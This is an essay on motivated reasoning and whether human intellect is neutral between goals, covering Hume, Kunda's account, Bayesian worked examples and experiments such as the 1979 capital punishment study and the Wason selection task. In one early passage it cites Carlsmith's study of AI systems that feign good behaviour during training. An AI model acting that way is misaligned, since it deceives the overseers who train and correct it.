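# Motivated reasoning, the argumentative theory of reason, and whether human intellect is neutral between goals

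## What would a goal-neutral reasoner be?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that leans towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants to reach it, as when a smoker finds fault with every study linking cigarettes to cancer. Social psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how common it is and what causes it. According to the more recent argumentative theory of reason, advocated by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, reasoning evolved for producing arguments to convince other people and for evaluating their arguments, rather than for thinking things through alone.

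Motivated reasoning and the argumentative theory of reason both bear on a common picture of the human mind, in which a person has goals and a separate intellect for working out how to reach them. If the goals change, the person uses the same intellect to pursue the new ones. Economists rely on something like this picture when they model a consumer as a set of preferences plus a capacity to calculate, and so do courts when they expect an advocate to serve any client equally well. Goal-neutrality is the claim that human intellect does work this way and can serve any goal without favouring one over another.

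### Hume's slave and Carlsmith's engine

The best-known precursor of the claim comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in steering the will. By a passion he meant any desire or emotion, including calm ones such as kindness to children.

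Hume argues that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither kind can motivate action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason cannot produce one. Hume therefore concludes, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

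Hume also holds that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. People may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief (such as fear of something that does not exist) or leads them to choose means that will not work. Otherwise it is not contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Reason, as Hume describes it, is neutral between goals because it does not rank one final aim above another.

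All of this concerns action, and leaves open whether the passion that motivates a person also distorts their judgement about how to act. Hume wrote that passions give way the moment a person sees that a belief behind them is false. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, stops longing for it on learning that it tastes bad. The example assumes that the longing did not interfere with the learning. But although Hume called reason the slave of the passions, he did not think that people under their influence always judged accurately. Elsewhere in the same work, in *Of the influence of belief*, he wrote that passions are "very favourable to belief"; a coward readily accepts every report of danger, and a gloomy person believes anything that feeds the gloom.

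A modern version of the picture comes from AI research. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that some writers on the question talk as if an AI had two parts. One is a "goal slot", which holds the system's goal. The other is a "goal-achieving engine", made up of a model of the world, a capacity to reason from ends to means, and whatever other skills the system has. On this view, if the goal in the slot changes, the same engine immediately starts working towards the new one.

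Carlsmith doubted that humans have this structure. He imagined a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and asked whether some tiny adjustment to the strengths of his synapses would turn him into a person devoted to the very distant future. It seemed to him that no such adjustment exists. Yet he also granted people a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", because one can describe an unfamiliar task to a person and often get a decent job on the first try. (Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote the slot-and-engine passage and doubt that training would build such a slot even in an AI.)

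### Four claims in one

Carlsmith's doubt and his concession can both be right, because goal-neutrality covers four claims: redirection, separation, even competence and no built-in purpose.

Redirection means that a person can use the same reasoning ability for a new goal. For example, an accountant who leaves a private firm for the tax office starts hunting for the loopholes she used to exploit. A gun to the head can make a person do almost anything, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, points out in *General purpose intelligence* that the victim will put great effort into the gunman's goals while remaining exactly as intelligent as before. Employees do much the same for a salary, even writing long press releases they disagree with. A mind cannot pursue a goal that it cannot represent, but this limit hardly matters for adult humans and ordinary goals. The essay *beliefs are chosen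 to serve goals* gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which can avoid heat and cold but cannot want a nice job.

Separation means that a person's conclusions from given evidence do not depend on what they want to be true. If separation holds, supporters of two opposing football teams who watch a replay of the same tackle, and who began with the same opinion of the player, will agree on whether it was a foul. What people want may still determine what they look into. Someone may read a surveyor's report because they hope to buy the house, and separation fails only if that hope changes what they conclude from the report.

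A person has even competence if they reason equally well whichever conclusion or goal is at stake. Suppose a man checks the figures three times when his tax bill is larger than he expected, but would have paid one that was smaller than expected without checking. His arithmetic is good, but he uses it to check only unwelcome results.

Reasoning would have no built-in purpose if evolution had not shaped it for one particular task. Reading is an example of such an ability, because writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have adapted people to it, and people use the same skill to read recipes and contracts. A newborn's sucking reflex, by contrast, evolved for feeding.

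A reasoner can have some of these properties without the others. A barrister who argues well for the prosecution in one trial and for the defence in the next has redirection. But after three weeks of building the defence, she has come to believe her client, though the evidence of innocence is no stronger than it was on the first day. If she had been assigned to the prosecution, she would now believe he was guilty. This is a failure of separation, and experiments on people who have to argue an assigned position have looked for this kind of shift. A scrupulous scientist, by contrast, may weigh the evidence on a rival's theory without regard to his hopes, yet write a feeble case for it when an editor asks him for the best one possible. He has separation but lacks redirection and even competence.

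The tax bill shows that uneven competence can leave separation intact on one occasion but becomes a failure of separation when repeated often enough. If this year's bill happens to be correct, the man ends up with the right belief whether he checks it or not, and his wish to pay less hasn't affected his conclusion. Checking may even be a sensible use of his time, since he stands to gain by finding an error against him and has nothing to gain by finding one in his favour. But if he does this for thirty years, he will catch the errors against him and miss the ones in his favour, so his idea of what he has owed will be too low.

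The evolutionary claim is the least connected to the rest of the argument. Legs evolved for walking and running but also work very well for pedaling bicycles, so an ability that evolved for one purpose can serve another. Nobody evolved to do written arithmetic, yet the man with the tax bill can still use it selectively. Even if Mercier and Sperber are right about the origin of reasoning, we would need further evidence to show that people cannot use it well for other purposes.

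A mind that stored its goal in a slot separate from its reasoning and its model of the world would have redirection, separation and even competence by design. Its goal could be replaced without changing its beliefs, and it would reason as well toward the new goal as toward the old one. Whether it had a built-in purpose would depend on its history, which no one could infer from its design.

### The ideal in numbers

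Separation has an exact form in probability theory. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence. A reasoner starts with a prior belief P(H), which is how probable she thinks the claim is before she sees the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability she should assign to the claim once she has seen it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [ P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H) ]

Here P(E | H) is the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

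Suppose a woman wants to buy a house and thinks its walls are equally likely to be damp or dry, so her prior for damp is 0.5. A surveyor's meter gives a high reading, as it does in 60 per cent of damp houses and 20 per cent of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of damp is now (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Only the ratio of the two percentages matters. A high reading is three times as likely if the house is damp, so odds of one to one become three to one.

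The formula has no term for what anyone hopes. The buyer wants the house to be dry, but she should still end at 0.75. A builder who repairs damp walls and would like the job should also end at 0.75 if he starts from the same prior.

Goals come in at the next step, through a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the reasoner wants it. The reasoner picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Money can stand in for utility here. Suppose the purchase is worth £40,000 to the buyer if the house is dry and costs her £30,000 if it is damp. Before the reading she could expect to gain 0.5 × £40,000 − 0.5 × £30,000 = £5,000, so buying made sense. After it she can expect to lose £12,500, so she should not buy. The builder spends £100 worth of time on writing a quotation,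 and a quotation for a damp house brings him £160 on average. Before the reading he could expect to lose £20 by writing one, but now he can expect to gain £20, so he should write it. A goal-neutral reasoner would work this way, using the same belief to choose different actions for different goals.

Now suppose the buyer's hope affects the first step. She loves the kitchen, tells herself that damp meters are unreliable, and treats a high reading as equally likely in a damp house and a dry one. The ratio becomes 1, her belief stays at 0.5, and she buys. This breaks separation if she would have taken a low reading as proof that the walls were sound, because her hope would then be determining which readings she trusts. If she would have ignored a low reading too, she simply distrusts meters.

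The rule does not specify where the prior comes from. A neighbour who knows the street and starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.43 from the same reading without any wish entering the calculation, so disagreement after shared evidence does not by itself show motivated reasoning. Occasionally a wish is relevant to the calculation. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will probably study harder, so she may reasonably rate her chances a little higher.

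A person can meet the ideal without working through these sums, which hardly anyone does in daily life. Their conclusions only need to be roughly the same as if the wish had played no part.

### Directional goals, accuracy goals and myside bias

Much of the vocabulary for describing departures from the ideal comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of one's reasoning. A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion, while an accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct one, whatever it is. Experimenters typically induce an accuracy goal by making mistakes more consequential without making any answer more attractive than the others. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, though "motivated reasoning" more often refers only to the directional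 kind. An accuracy goal doesn't threaten separation, because it doesn't favor any particular conclusion.

Separation can also fail only partly. On Kunda's account, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The house buyer can explain away a meter reading more easily than water running down the wall.

Myside bias is the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes or supports. It often accompanies a directional goal, since people tend to want their own side to be right, but it can occur without one. For example, a patient who is convinced that he has a serious illness may take every twinge as confirmation, even though he wants to be wrong. Hume's coward is a similar case, and both show that reasoning can be biased without being wishful.

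### Human minds and possible minds

The orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence resembles goal-neutrality but is a different claim. Bostrom (2012), who named it in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. He allowed for exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view of motivation. Bostrom noted that even if some beliefs could move an agent to act by themselves, a strong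 enough desire for something else could override them.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that for every goal there is at least one possible agent that could pursue it intelligently, though a particular design may suit some goals and not others. Human goal-neutrality is instead a claim about one particular design, that the human mind can pursue every goal equally well.

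For every goal, there may be some possible mind that reasons well in pursuit of it, even if no single mind reasons equally well for all goals. If humans reason poorly when pursuing certain goals, that is no evidence that every other possible mind would too. Bias in human reasoning therefore cannot refute the orthogonality thesis, however severe the bias is. Bostrom introduces the thesis by remarking that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds.

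The orthogonality thesis does not help show that humans are neutral between goals, either. A chess program and a route planner each serve their own goal very well, but neither can do the other's work. The thesis would hold in a world with one such specialist for every combination of goal and intelligence level, even though none of them could apply its intelligence to a different goal.

Evidence about people does matter to one kind of argument for the thesis. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who pay a fortune for each paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, so, according to the argument, an agent that simply wanted paperclips need not have any either. Armstrong uses the examples of a gunman and an employer in a similar way. Both arguments start from people's ability to direct their reasoning toward goals that others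 give them. If people turned out to reason badly about goals they had adopted only for pay, these arguments would be somewhat weaker, and defenders of the thesis would rely more on others, such as the existence of theoretical designs that work with any utility function.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues against the orthogonality thesis but does not separate it from the question of whether human thinking is goal-neutral. He claims that natural selection has given organisms a great many built-in preferences, like the distaste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry, and that human thinking therefore never keeps knowledge apart from values. He says language models absorb the same mixture from human writing, so orthogonality does not apply to them. This counts against goal-neutrality in people, but an objection to a thesis about all possible minds needs a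 further premise. Heylighen's is that any intelligence needs values at every step to tell it what is relevant, because without them it would face more possible courses of action than any computer could examine. If he is right, a workable mind must have preferences at work throughout its thinking, but they need not be human ones. A devoted paperclip maker could have paperclip-making preferences at every step. His argument is therefore a problem for the idea that a mind's goals are separate from its reasoning, but much less of a problem for orthogonality.

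*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, denies that intelligence is a neutral engine that can be bolted onto any goal. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, but disputes that arbitrary goals would in practice survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. Whether human intellect is neutral is also a question about what happens in practice, and should be answered by looking at experiments on people who have a stake in the conclusion.

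## How does wanting a conclusion change the way people reason?

In the 1970s some psychologists began to doubt that wishes affect reasoning at all. They pointed out that when a student who has passed every earlier exam blames a failure on bad luck, she may not be protecting her pride, because bad luck is a sensible guess. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had neglected to ask how wishes could affect reasoning, and much of her 1990 paper is an attempt to explain this.

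### A biased search for reasons

On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion look for reasons to accept it, and the wish influences which reasons they find. For example, a new student who hopes to do well at university searches her memory and recalls more of her successes than her failures. She may also combine things she knows into a new theory, such as that people as stubborn as she is tend to get good degrees. If the case looks sound, she accepts the conclusion. She does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to reach it.

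Kunda and two colleagues tested the first step by leading some students to think that introverts do better academically and others to think that extraverts do. They then asked the students for memories of their own behaviour. Those led to see introversion as an advantage came up with more introverted memories and produced them faster. Other researchers told people that brushing their teeth was either good or bad for them. Those told it was bad reported brushing less often in recent weeks.

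A wish can also affect which rules of inference a person applies. In one puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green. Suppose the witness is right 80 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent of the city's cabs are green. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cab was green is (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85), or about 0.41. Most people ignore the share of green cabs and trust the witness. But when Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked people to answer as though they were the green cab company's lawyer, they used that share, and their estimates fell considerably when green cabs were rare.

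Kunda cautioned that the pretend lawyers may have searched for a rule that would help their client, or they may have thought harder in general and happened to find a helpful one. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to test whether lawyers stop using the share of green cabs when it hurts their client.

Finally, people use the memories and rules they have retrieved to judge new evidence. Sherman and Kunda (1989) had people read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version caffeine made the disease worse, and in the other it held it back. Heavy coffee drinkers who read the first version and light caffeine consumers who read the second were less persuaded than the other participants. They also listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and gave lower ratings to features such as its sample size.

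Kunda suggested that a wish may affect the search only by determining which question a person asks. Someone who would like to be outgoing asks herself "Am I outgoing?", and people generally test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. In one experiment, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour than people asked whether they were introverted, though nobody had given either group a reason to prefer one answer. If wishes have no other effect, a person with the opposite wish would follow the same procedure from the opposite starting point. Separation would still fail, since the conclusion would depend on the wish, but the procedure would favour no goal. Kunda left open whether wishes do more, for example by keeping a person asking one question after another ("Is the method faulty?", "Is the researcher incompetent?") until she gets an answer she likes.

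### Remembering, choosing and judging

The experimental evidence for bias is much stronger at some of these stages than at others. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews research on what people remember, what they choose to read or hear, and how they evaluate the information they get.

A 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found that people remembered information that suited their views better than information that didn't. The effect was small and varied a lot from study to study, and more recent work suggests that selective memory is often not a major factor. One likely reason is that a person who wants to rebut an argument has to remember it. Someone who admires a politician may forget his scandal, but may just as easily remember it in detail and have an excuse ready.

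People also prefer newspapers, websites and company that agree with them, and even clinical psychologists show this preference when they diagnose patients. Here too the studies vary. A committed environmentalist, for example, may read a climate sceptic's blog to see what the other side is up to. Researchers can attribute both avoidance of hostile material and close attention to it to motivated reasoning, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

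Evaluation avoids this problem, and Hutmacher and colleagues regard it as the clearest case. The experimenter gives everyone the same information, or two versions that differ only in their conclusion, and compares the judgements of people who welcome the conclusion with those of people who do not. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled experiments of this type on American politics. The average correlation between how well the information suited a person's side and how favourably the person judged it was 0.245, and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). The bias was dependable but modest, with political convenience accounting for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in judgements (0.245 squared).

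### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper published the most famous experiment on evaluation in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. One study used figures over time and the other compared different states. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so that a real difference in quality between the methods could not explain the results.

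The students first saw a card with only the result of a study and said how much it had changed their minds. They then read a fuller description, with criticisms of the method and the researchers' replies, and rated the study on scales from −8 to 8. The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people, using the same format and wording. The average ratings were as follows:

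| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.00 | −1.54 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.68 |

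In both experiments, each side rated the study that agreed with it about two to four points higher than the one that disagreed. The opponents in 1979 rated both studies poorly, but they rated the one they disagreed with lower.

The students also reported how their attitudes had changed. After seeing only the result card, supporters who read that the death penalty did not deter said they had moved 0.7 points against it, and opponents who read that it did deter said they had moved 0.4 points in its favour. After reading the details and criticisms of the same studies, supporters said the study finding no deterrence had moved them 0.7 points towards capital punishment, and opponents said the study finding deterrence had moved them 0.9 points away from it. This fits Kunda's view that people need a justification, since the students accepted unwelcome results until they had objections to use against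 them. But the experimenters supplied those objections, so the experiment does not show that the students would have thought of them unaided.

After reading both studies, supporters reported that they had shifted 1.5 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart. This conclusion is the weak part of the experiment. Guess and Coppock point out that every student read both studies, so there was no control group. The shifts were also the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. Several later teams measured attitudes before and after instead, and none of those replications found that the two sides had moved apart. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.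 *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that some people moved from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

So people rate evidence as poor when it goes against them, yet it usually still moves them somewhat in the right direction. (Whether they rate it as poor because they dislike the conclusion or because they already thought it unlikely is a separate dispute.)

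Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, looked for a way to reduce the bias in ratings. Telling people to be objective and unbiased had no effect. But people who were asked how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way no longer favoured their own side. They evidently knew how to hold both studies to one standard but had not thought to do it, as one would expect if the bias comes from the questions people ask themselves.

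### More thinking, or a different kind?

Psychologists have described two ways a wish might bias an evaluation. It might change the kind of reasoning a person uses. For example, a voter might judge a politician she dislikes by how politicians ought to behave, and one she likes by how other politicians actually behave. Either standard is legitimate, but she picks whichever gives the verdict she prefers. A wish might also change the amount of reasoning, so that a person accepts good news at once and examines bad news carefully.

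Much of the evidence for the second comes from the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), he and David Lopez had students judge another student's intelligence from information on cards, turned over one at a time. According to an account by Decision Science News, students who liked the person kept turning cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In two further experiments, students took a medical test. Those who got an unwelcome result took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more reasons why the test might have gone wrong, such as unusual recent habits.

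Molden and Higgins's survey of the field, *Motivated Thinking*, describes a follow-up from 1998. Ditto and his colleagues told all the participants that they had tested positive for TAA, an enzyme that does not exist. Half learned that TAA was good for their health and half that it was bad. The experimenters also told some people that the test gave a false positive 10 per cent of the time, and others that it did so only 0.05 per cent of the time. If the test never misses a real case, a positive result is 10 times as likely in someone with the enzyme as in someone without it at the first error rate, and 2,000 times as likely at the second. People who thought TAA was healthy rated the test as highly valid whichever error rate they were given. People who thought it was harmful were too dismissive of the test, but they took the error rate into account. They largely dismissed the less reliable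 version and trusted the more reliable one somewhat more.

Ditto's group also found that people became much less critical of unwelcome evidence when they had to perform another mental task at the same time. This is good evidence that the difference is in how much people think, because if they rejected bad news by reflex, a distraction should not make them more accepting of it. Finding fault takes effort that people cannot make while they are busy with another task.

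*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found the same pattern with arguments. Participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted what they already believed, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

Checking unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence can by itself produce a substantial bias, even in someone who reads all the evidence correctly. Suppose a medical test is wrong one time in five, whether the patient is ill or well. A man accepts a healthy result immediately, but if the test says he is ill, he repeats it once and goes by the second result. If he is ill, he will wrongly conclude that he is well with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If he is well, he will wrongly conclude that he is ill with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The entire bias comes from his decision about when to stop testing. As in the tax bill example,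 uneven competence has led to a failure of separation.

The two mechanisms are compatible, so a person may well scrutinise bad news longer and also judge it by a different standard. Hutmacher and colleagues say researchers still cannot tell which processes are at work in a given case.

### When a wish improves reasoning

If people think harder about claims they dislike, they should sometimes reason better about them. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

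The original puzzle has four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to choose exactly the cards one has to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The K is irrelevant because the rule does not apply to consonants. Choosing the 4 is a tempting mistake, but neither a vowel nor a consonant behind it would break the rule. In general, to test a rule of the form "if p, then q", one should check p and not-q, because only these can reveal a case of p without q.

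Only about one person in five gets this right. Most people see that they need the E, but they often add the 4 and leave out the 7. Wason thought they were looking for cases that would confirm the rule rather than refute it. Offering money for the right answer helps very little.

Dawson and colleagues reasoned that someone who hates a rule will look for exceptions to it. In their first experiment, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire on "emotional lability" (how strong and changeable a person's emotions are) and learned whether they scored high or low. They then heard about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some students had to test the hypothesis that everyone in the study with low lability had died early, and others had to test the same hypothesis about people with high lability. To do this, they had to choose two of four cards, which read "low emotional lability", "high emotional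 lability", "early death" and "late death".

Students testing the rule about low lability had to pick the cards "low" and "late death" to be correct. When the rule threatened people with the student's own score, 46 per cent chose correctly (11 of 24), compared with 10 per cent (2 of 20) when it threatened only the other type. Nearly everyone picked "low", but the groups differed in whether they also picked "late death", the card that could prove the rule wrong.

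In the second experiment, 80 students could choose as many cards as they liked, as in Wason's version. They tested stereotypes that they or their fellow participants had supplied, such as "All Asian Americans are smart". Of the 31 students testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 per cent found the right answer, compared with 16 per cent of the other 49. Familiarity does not explain the gap, because people also know the flattering stereotypes about their own group, and only 14 per cent of those testing one found the right answer.

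These results bear on even competence. The first experiment assigned rules to students at random, so the threatened and unthreatened students should have been about equally able, yet their success rates differed by 36 percentage points. If that figure is roughly right, about a third of the unthreatened students could have solved the puzzle but didn't, because they had no reason to dislike the rule. Testing their reasoning on a neutral topic would have badly underestimated what they could do.

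Wanting the rule to be false did not make the students better at logic. Dawson and colleagues did not expect those who succeeded to do better on a later version with letters and numbers, because they had probably been guided by a feeling that the rule couldn't be right rather than an understanding of how to test one. Wanting a rule to be true did no visible harm either. Students testing a flattering stereotype did about as badly as those with no stake, though the flattering group had only 14 students and most people fail the puzzle anyway.

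Both experiments were small, and the effect may be less consistent outside the laboratory. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* describes a variant of the task that people did just before or just after the 2012 US presidential election, using claims like those pundits make. It reports no simple advantage for unwelcome claims. Performance depended jointly on the person's ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether the vote had already taken place.

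Thomas Gilovich, one of the three experimenters, describes the difference in standards as two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like, and they can find some evidence for almost anything. They ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike, and they can nearly always find some flaw, though sometimes they have to accept the claim anyway.

### Where the wish runs out

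How far people can shift a conclusion toward the one they want depends first on how much the evidence leaves open to interpretation. Most people think they are above average in sensitivity, because each can define sensitivity by whatever they are good at. This tendency shrinks when an experimenter fixes the definition. In another experiment that Kunda describes, students watched a man get a perfect score in a sample of a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower, and attributed more of his performance to luck, than those who expected to be his partner. They still rated him as better than average, because they had just seen him answer everything correctly.

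Very thin evidence can limit motivated reasoning as much as very clear evidence does. People who expect to go on a date with someone usually like that person more than others do. But when white men expecting to date a white woman knew only trivial things about her, such as the foods and colours she liked, they rated her no more highly than men who were going to meet her only briefly. Apparently they knew nothing they could use to justify a higher rating.

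Errors can also have serious consequences. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of an athlete whose belief in her own talent may keep her training, but who will give it up if every attempt to demonstrate the talent fails. Kunda suspected that people might often reason less honestly when more is at stake. Someone who will suffer badly for being wrong thinks longer, and if she also has a favourite conclusion, she may spend the extra time defending it. Nobody had properly tested this when Kunda wrote. She also noted that people play down early signs of skin cancer, where a mistake can be fatal. They may differ from the athlete because a race exposes a false belief within minutes, while a tumour may take years. If so, the consequences of an error restrain people only when they come soon enough.

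Lastly, contrary evidence can become too strong to dismiss. Students who would have to pay higher tuition fees do not want to hear the case for raising them, but good arguments persuade them more than they persuade people the increase would not affect, because the students read more closely. Research by Redlawsk and colleagues (2010) suggests that voters with a favourite candidate reach a tipping point, after which they can no longer explain away bad news about that candidate and begin to change their minds.

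The house buyer with the damp meter shows why such a point should exist. A high reading is three times as likely in a damp house as in a dry one. If she starts at even odds and the readings are independent, two high ones bring her to nine to one, or 90 per cent confidence that the walls are damp. Now suppose that her love of the kitchen makes her treat each high reading as only one and a half times as likely in a damp house. Five high readings bring her to about 7.6 to one, so she needs a sixth to pass nine to one, and she may have bought the house by then. But enough high readings would eventually convince her unless she gave them no weight at all.

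## How can the effect of a wish be told apart from the effect of a prior belief?

The Stanford students who supported the death penalty in 1979 probably hoped that it deterred murder, but they also believed that it did. When they gave a low rating to a study that found no deterrence, either the hope or the belief could have been the cause. Most people with strong opinions would also like those opinions to be true. A reasoner with no wishes can therefore give the same answers as one defending a favourite conclusion. Psychologists and political scientists call this the problem of observational equivalence. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argued that research on climate opinions has this problem, because a person who dismisses a climate report may want the truth but distrust the people who wrote it.

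Celniker's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, gives an everyday case. A man has credited Mark Twain with a certain saying for years. A friend shows him expert research concluding that Twain never said it, but he doesn't change his mind. He may not want to admit that he has been misinforming people, or he may trust the relative who told him about the saying more than he trusts a search of old newspapers, and his refusal looks the same in either case.

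### A reasoner with no wishes

A small calculation shows how closely the effect of a prior belief can resemble the effect of a wish. Suppose a study of some policy has a 70 per cent chance of being sound. A sound study reports the truth 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 50 per cent. This study reports that the policy works. Before reading it, Anna gave the policy an 80 per cent chance of working and Ben gave it 20 per cent. Neither of them cares whether it works.

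By Anna's lights, a sound study had a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 chance of reporting success, and an unsound one had a 0.5 chance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the study is sound:

Anna: (0.7 × 0.74) / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.518 / 0.668 ≈ 0.78

For Ben, a sound study had only a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 chance of reporting success:

Ben: (0.7 × 0.26) / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.182 / 0.332 ≈ 0.55

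If the study had reported that the policy fails, the two figures would have been reversed. Each person therefore rates the same methods 0.23 higher when the result agrees with their prior belief. An experimenter who expected motivated reasoning would think both people had shown it.

The study also changes what they think of the policy. Averaged over sound and unsound studies, a favourable report is about three and a half times as likely if the policy works as if it does not. Anna's belief that it works rises from 0.8 to 0.93. Ben's rises from 0.2 to 0.47, even though he thinks less of the study than he did before he knew its result. People in the death penalty experiments behaved in much the same way. They rated evidence against their view as poor but still shifted somewhat towards it, and neither response proves that a wish influenced them.

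Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, applied this objection to the two most common experimental designs in the field. In an "outcome switching" experiment, like the one on the death penalty, people read about identical methods that lead to a welcome or an unwelcome result. In a "party cue" experiment, they read about an identical policy backed by their own party or the other one. Both designs assign people to conditions at random, so the two groups are alike, but the two texts differ in more than how welcome they are. A switched result is also more or less believable, given what the reader already thinks, and an endorsement is informative to anyone who thinks her party is usually right.

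### What the pooled correlation measures

Ditto et al.'s meta-analysis of partisan bias covered 51 experiments of these two types, with more than 18,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.245. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in 2019 that this correlation was not evidence of bias, because it is rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes.

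Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the meta-analysis had allowed for this. The meta-analysis left out experiments that measured only people's general attitude after reading, and kept those that asked them to judge the information itself. Ditto argued that Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a prior belief with evidence, but not a way to work out how strong the evidence is. A person who judged every study by how well it fit his existing opinions could never learn that they were wrong. Ditto also compared the experiments with research on prejudice. If a teacher gives the same essay a lower mark when it has a woman's name on it, psychologists call that bias without asking about the teacher's priors.

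The example of Anna and Ben gives some support to Baron and Jost's argument. Neither Anna nor Ben can see whether the study is sound, and a surprising result is some evidence that it isn't. Ben can also still change his mind, since a second, independent study with the same result would raise his confidence from 0.47 to about 0.76.

Ditto's reply is stronger where readers can see the feature they are judging. For example, whether ten pairs of states are enough for a comparison does not depend on its result. But the pooled experiments also measure people's approval of policies and of politicians' conduct, where a party label may carry real information. The figure of 0.245 therefore combines the effects of wishes and prior beliefs, and nobody can tell from the average how much each contributes.

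Several of the same researchers later took a softer position. In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) concluded that motivational and cognitive factors both contribute to partisan bias. They recommended that researchers identify the causes of the bias instead of trying to decide whether partisans are rational. Whether separation holds is also a causal question, so the answer does not depend on how one defines "rational".

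### Giving people a side at random

One way to separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief is to assign the wish at random. The 1998 experiment did this with a fictional enzyme, TAA, about which nobody could have had a prior opinion. Ditto lists it among the experiments that held prior beliefs equal. People may not have expected good and bad results equally, though, because those who felt well had some reason to find a bad result more surprising.

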